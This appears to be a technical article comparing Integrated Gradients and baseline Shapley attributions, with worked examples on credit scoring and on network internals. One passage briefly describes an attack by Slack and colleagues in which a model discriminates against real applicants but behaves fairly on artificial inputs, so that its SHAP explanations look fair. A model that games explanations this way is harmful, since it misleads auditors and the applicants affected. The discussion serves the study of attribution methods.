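A sentence of 20 words has 20 attributions for single words. Adding scores for pairs brings the total to 210, and adding scores for groups of three brings it to 1,350. Muschalik and colleagues describe the choice of k as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the table for min(1, 3, 8), adding the three pair scores with Faith-Shap cut the squared error to a tenth. Scoring every pair of 20 features adds 190 scores, and Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that interactions make explanations harder to understand.

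One solution is to show the attributions first and break down only those the user cares about. In "not great", the Shapley attribution of 0.5 for "great" splits into 2.0 from the word itself and −1.5 from its interaction with "not". In a sentence of 20 words, breaking down one word takes 20 numbers, instead of the 210 needed to break down every word. Shapley-Taylor at order 2, Integrated Hessians and meta-attributions all allow this, because their scores add up to the attribution being explained.

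Janizek and colleagues used a similar approach on a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The attributions showed that the drug Venetoclax mattered most, but its effect varied between samples. Using Integrated Hessians, the researchers traced part of the variation to a negative interaction with another drug, Artemisinin, and external data confirmed it. This finding involved one of the 761,995 possible pairs among the model's 1,235 features.

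Software can also pick out the pairs with the largest scores, but the ranking depends on the method. Integrated Hessians can rank a min with nearly tied inputs first because of the smoothing. ArchDetect's ranking depends on the units of the inputs. For example, counting single wheels instead of pairs cuts the strength of the interaction in min(x1, x2) to a quarter. A user can check a top-ranked pair with the four model runs described for "not" and "great" before relying on it.

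## Does the disagreement matter for real models, and how should a user choose?

The function min(x1, x2) isolates the disagreement, but trained models mix interactions with many other effects. Of three studies that compare the two approaches on fitted models, two found mostly small gaps and one found a large gap.

### Simulated data and credit records

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, researchers at Wells Fargo fitted ReLU networks to data simulated from two known functions, with 10,000 samples from each and features between −1 and 2. They compared the two methods at 100 points, using a baseline of 0.5 for every feature. The first function was additive, so the methods agree on the function itself, and any gap on the fitted network had to come from interactions the network introduced while approximating it. The researchers found such gaps but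 judged them insubstantial.

The second function was

x1 + x2 + … + x8 + x1x2 + 0.5x3x4² + 2 max(x5, x6) + 1.5|x7 + x8|.

Here the gaps were larger for the features inside max, the absolute value and x3x4², but they were not much larger on the fitted network than on the true function. The researchers conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and that users should choose the more convenient method.

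The results appear only as histograms, so it's hard to tell how much the gaps would matter to someone reading a single explanation. From the true function's formula, we can calculate that the gap for x5 averages 0.25, which is modest compared with the 0.75 that its linear term contributes on average. But individual explanations can differ much more. At x5 = 1.5 and x6 = 1.7, IG gives x5 an attribution of 1, while baseline Shapley gives it 2.

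Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, trained two neural networks on real credit records from Kaggle to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a payment. The nine input features include counts of earlier late payments. The first network was ordinary, and the second was built so that a longer delay always counts as more serious than a shorter one. Both reached an AUC of about 80%, meaning they ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter about 80% of the time. With a baseline of zero, IG and baseline Shapley gave similar attributions overall.

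Chen objects to the credit baseline Shapley gives per late payment. In the second network, one borrower had two payments at least 90 days late and one 60 to 89 days late. Baseline Shapley gave each of the longer delays less credit than the shorter one. IG can't do this in such a model, because it credits each payment with an average slope, and the slope is never smaller for the longer delay.

A simpler function shows the cause. For log(1 + 10x1 + 9x2) at (4, 1), with a zero baseline, baseline Shapley gives (2.7, 1.3) and IG gives (3.2, 0.7). Per unit, baseline Shapley gives x1 about 0.7 and x2 1.3, although x1 has the larger coefficient. This happens because the function flattens as it rises and baseline Shapley adds all four units of x1 at once, so most of them are added after the steep part of the curve.

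Chen's ordinary network also had a fault that neither method revealed. Comparing its predictions for one and two payments 30 to 59 days late was enough to find the fault, because the second late payment lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.015. Both methods still gave that feature a positive attribution, and baseline Shapley's attribution even rose.

### When the corners leave the data

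Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), of the credit-scoring software company Zest AI, found the large gap in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*. They trained an ensemble of randomised decision trees with two features on 600 points that lay mostly along a diagonal, so the features rose and fell together. They explained 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 training points as baselines and averaging the results.

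They used an extension called Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) to apply IG to trees. At first, both GIG and the Shapley value gave the two features nearly equal credit. They then retrained the model with extra points scattered over the whole plane, but kept the same baselines and explained the same points. With 100 extra points, the Shapley value gave the first feature more than twice as much credit as the second for some points. With 200, the ratio reached about 6. GIG's attributions changed much less.

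Both methods used the same baselines, so the gap came from how they divide interactions. A Shapley corner combines one point's x1 with another point's x2, so it often lies far from the diagonal. Ward and colleagues argue that a model's output there can be close to arbitrary, and that the straight line used by Integrated Gradients is safer because it usually stays nearer the data.

That is a good reason for caution, but the Shapley values changed because the model had learned from the extra points what happens away from the diagonal. One could also say, then, that they mislead only a user who doesn't care about such inputs. Ward and colleagues, who also helped to develop GIG, chose the test distribution to bring out the difference, so the factor of 6 isn't evidence of how large the difference typically is. They conclude that neither algorithm is better in general.

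### Baselines and estimation error

Outside controlled studies, two explanations often differ for reasons unrelated to interactions. Suppose a lender rates income and credit history from 0 to 10 and scores each applicant by the lower rating. An applicant rated 1 for income and 3 for history scores 1. The table uses two baselines, a blank applicant (0, 0) and a typical one (5, 2).

| Method | Baseline | Income | History |
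|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline Shapley | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG | (5, 2) | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Baseline Shapley | (5, 2) | −1.5 | 0.5 |

If one analyst reports the first row and another reports the last, their attributions to income differ by 2.5 and have opposite signs. Almost all of this difference comes from the baseline. With the typical applicant as the baseline for both, the methods differ by only 0.1. Sampled Shapley with 25 orderings also has a standard error of 0.1 here, so sampling error in a single run could cancel the gap or double it.

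Sarpong and Commey propose checking for such causes in order. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares the baselines and the definitions of an absent feature, and finally measures the numerical error against a run with a larger budget. Only a gap that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. They mention a study by Krishna and colleagues in which six attribution methods had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Much of that disagreement may come from methods that compute different quantities, so it is weak evidence about how IG and the Shapley value divide interactions.

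### Three questions about the loan

The applicant who scored 1 might ask which feature limits the score now, which features are necessary for it, or what would change it, and these questions have different answers.

Income currently limits the score. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG reflects this by attributing 1 to income and 0 to credit history. With the typical applicant as the baseline, IG also attributes 0.6 to credit history, because it was the lower rating for part of the path. A user can find the limiting rating without a baseline by raising each rating slightly, one at a time, and seeing which increase raises the score.

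The score needs both features, which is consistent with baseline Shapley's (0.5, 0.5). But equal or positive attributions don't prove that a model needs a feature. If the lender used the higher rating instead, baseline Shapley would give (0.5, 2.5), even though resetting income to 0 would leave the score at 3. Resetting one feature at a time distinguishes the two cases.

Neither method says what would change the score, or by how much. Running the model on altered inputs does:

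| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income from 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Income from 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Income from 1 to 5 | 3 |
| History from 3 to 5 | 1 |
| Both ratings to 4 | 4 |

If the lender requires a score of 4, an applicant who relied on IG would work only on income and get stuck at 3. An applicant who relied on baseline Shapley might start with credit history and gain nothing until income caught up.

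Direct tests are better whenever the user can name the change they care about. They become unwieldy when a model has hundreds of features and the user doesn't know which combinations to try. Attributions can then suggest which features to test. Attributions are also the natural choice when someone needs to divide a total into parts that add up.

### What each method can run on

Ordinary IG doesn't work on decision trees, but the disagreement remains. When GIG's straight-line path crosses a threshold where the output jumps, GIG assigns the whole jump to that threshold's feature. If the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, GIG divides the jump using the Shapley formula. Suppose a tree approves a loan only if both the income and history ratings are above 0.5. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), history crosses its threshold first, which doesn't change the output. Income then crosses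 its threshold, and the output rises from 0 to 1. GIG therefore gives income all the credit, while baseline Shapley gives each feature half.

For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time, which avoids both exponential running time and sampling error. The Wells Fargo researchers recommend baseline Shapley for tabular data partly because tree models are common there. For other models with many features, the number of model calls remains the main obstacle.

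Another constraint is that the corners can be unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. A model can make discriminatory predictions for real applicants but not for artificial mixtures, so that its KernelSHAP explanations look fair. One remedy is to define v(S) as the average prediction over realistic inputs that share the known feature values. This requires a model of the data and changes the quantity that the Shapley value divides. When features are strongly correlated, the two definitions can give very different attributions.

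IG can also evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, such as the fractional counts of late payments that Chen points out. A user should therefore choose the method whose artificial inputs are less misleading for their data.

Google Cloud bases its recommendations mainly on whether a model has gradients:

| Model | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Tree ensembles and other non-differentiable models | Sampled Shapley |
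| Neural networks and other differentiable models, especially with many features | IG |
| Classifiers of natural photographs | XRAI |
| Classifiers of low-contrast images, such as X-rays | IG |

XRAI adds up IG attributions over regions of an image. Sampled Shapley also works on neural networks, but Google considers it needlessly compute-intensive for them. The guidance doesn't cover how the methods divide interactions, so a user who follows it may see the credit for a min split equally between two features in one model and given entirely to one feature in another.

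Google Cloud's Vertex Explainable AI still offers both methods, but Google deprecated it on March 16, 2026, and will shut it down on March 16, 2027. Google directs users to two open-source libraries, SHAP and LIME. SHAP specialises in Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model around the input. Captum, a library for models written in PyTorch, provides IG.

### Attribution between the layers of a network

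Researchers also use attribution inside networks, treating the activations in one layer (the numbers it passes on) as the features and an activation in a later layer as the output. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, chose IG to measure how strongly each variable in one layer affects each variable in the next, as a step towards finding modules inside a network.

Its main argument is that hidden layers have no natural axes. Income and credit history are separate things, but a layer's activations form a vector that a researcher can describe with rotated axes. If one axis points along the vector, the vector's values on the other axes are zero, so that one axis should receive all the attribution. IG meets this requirement because its straight-line path moves only in that direction.

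IG's straight path gives no credit to a direction in which the input does not differ from the baseline, but baseline Shapley's routes along the edges can. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, suppose we keep the two Shapley routes but measure credit on rotated axes, one along the vector (1, 3) and one at right angles to it. The first axis gets an average credit of 1.4 and the second gets −0.4, even though the vector has no component in the second direction. If we instead rotate the axes first and then compute baseline Shapley, the first axis gets 1 and the second gets 0. The argument therefore favours IG only if a single set of routes has to work for every choice of axes, which is reasonable to require for hidden layers but not for features with fixed meanings.

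A second reason is the amount of computation. To test one connection, a researcher can reset one variable and run the network once, which takes less computation than IG. But testing every connection between two layers of 1,000 variables this way takes a million runs. IG needs a fixed number of backward passes for each of the 1,000 later variables, because each pass gives that variable's slopes with respect to all the earlier variables at once.

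Critics of this use of IG question whether the slope near the baseline matters and whether attributions need to be complete at all. Defenders reply that without completeness or a similar constraint, attributions have no fixed scale and hardly count as shares. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and instead builds attributions from very simple functions whose explanations seem clear. For finding modules, a consistent measure of strength may be enough, even if the shares don't add up.

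Choosing a baseline is also harder inside a network. Attributions measured from each layer's mean activation, which seems a natural baseline, don't add up across layers because a layer's mean input generally doesn't produce its mean output. For example, if a ReLU receives −1 and 1 equally often, its mean input is 0 and its mean output is 0.5, but an input of 0 gives an output of 0. Apollo Research left this problem open. To combine attributions from many examples, it took their root mean square so that positive and negative effects wouldn't cancel, but the resulting averages no longer satisfy completeness.

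### What attributions can't reveal about a model

A positive attribution from a complete and linear method, such as IG or the Shapley value, doesn't in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models:

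- Model A returns z for every input z.
- Model B returns 3z up to z = 0.5 and 2 − z after that.

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in each case. Raising z slightly from 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

In their general theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for almost any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to bend a few times between the baseline and that neighbourhood, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size. They extend the result to many features using linearity, which here means that each feature in an additive model must get the attribution that its own one-feature function would get.

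Suppose a user tests whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature by looking only at the attribution. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case success rate on models whose output falls, and its specificity is its worst-case success rate on models whose output rises. The two can't add up to more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

The worst case might not apply to real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. They trained 10 networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. They moved each feature's value up and down by as much as 10% of its range, then tested whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular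 data, but every method was close to chance on images.

These results matter for the choice between IG and baseline Shapley because the two models above contain no interactions, so the methods agree on them, yet both fail. The theorem shows that agreement between two complete, linear methods is weak evidence about what changing the input would do. Sarpong and Commey cite it as a reason why attribution methods must disagree, but it doesn't show that.

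*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem as an unsurprising result about highly complex models, and offers its own impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The criticism seems too strong, since model B has only two linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes attributing predictions to groups of features.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution alone. A user who already knows that the loan score is a min with a zero baseline can safely infer from (1, 0) that income is the limiting feature. Without such knowledge, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times, as in the table of changes to the loan application.

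When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this case no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining a model may therefore change its explanation, even with the same method, baseline and data.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for any study that relies on attributions. It asks researchers to state:

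1. the model, the input and the exact output they are explaining, such as a probability or a logit
2. what counts as a feature, and any scaling or smoothing of the displayed attributions
3. the baseline, or the set of baselines
4. how the method represents absent features
5. the path, or the way it samples sets or orderings of features
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't
7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the estimated error
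8. whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply to the case.

Their credit model example shows how specific the answers should be. It gives the baselines as 1,000 reference records and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

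For the loan score, checklist items 3 to 5 would explain why one report gives attributions of (1, 0) and another gives (0.5, 0.5). The checklist has no item for interactions, so a careful report would also give the scores at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3).
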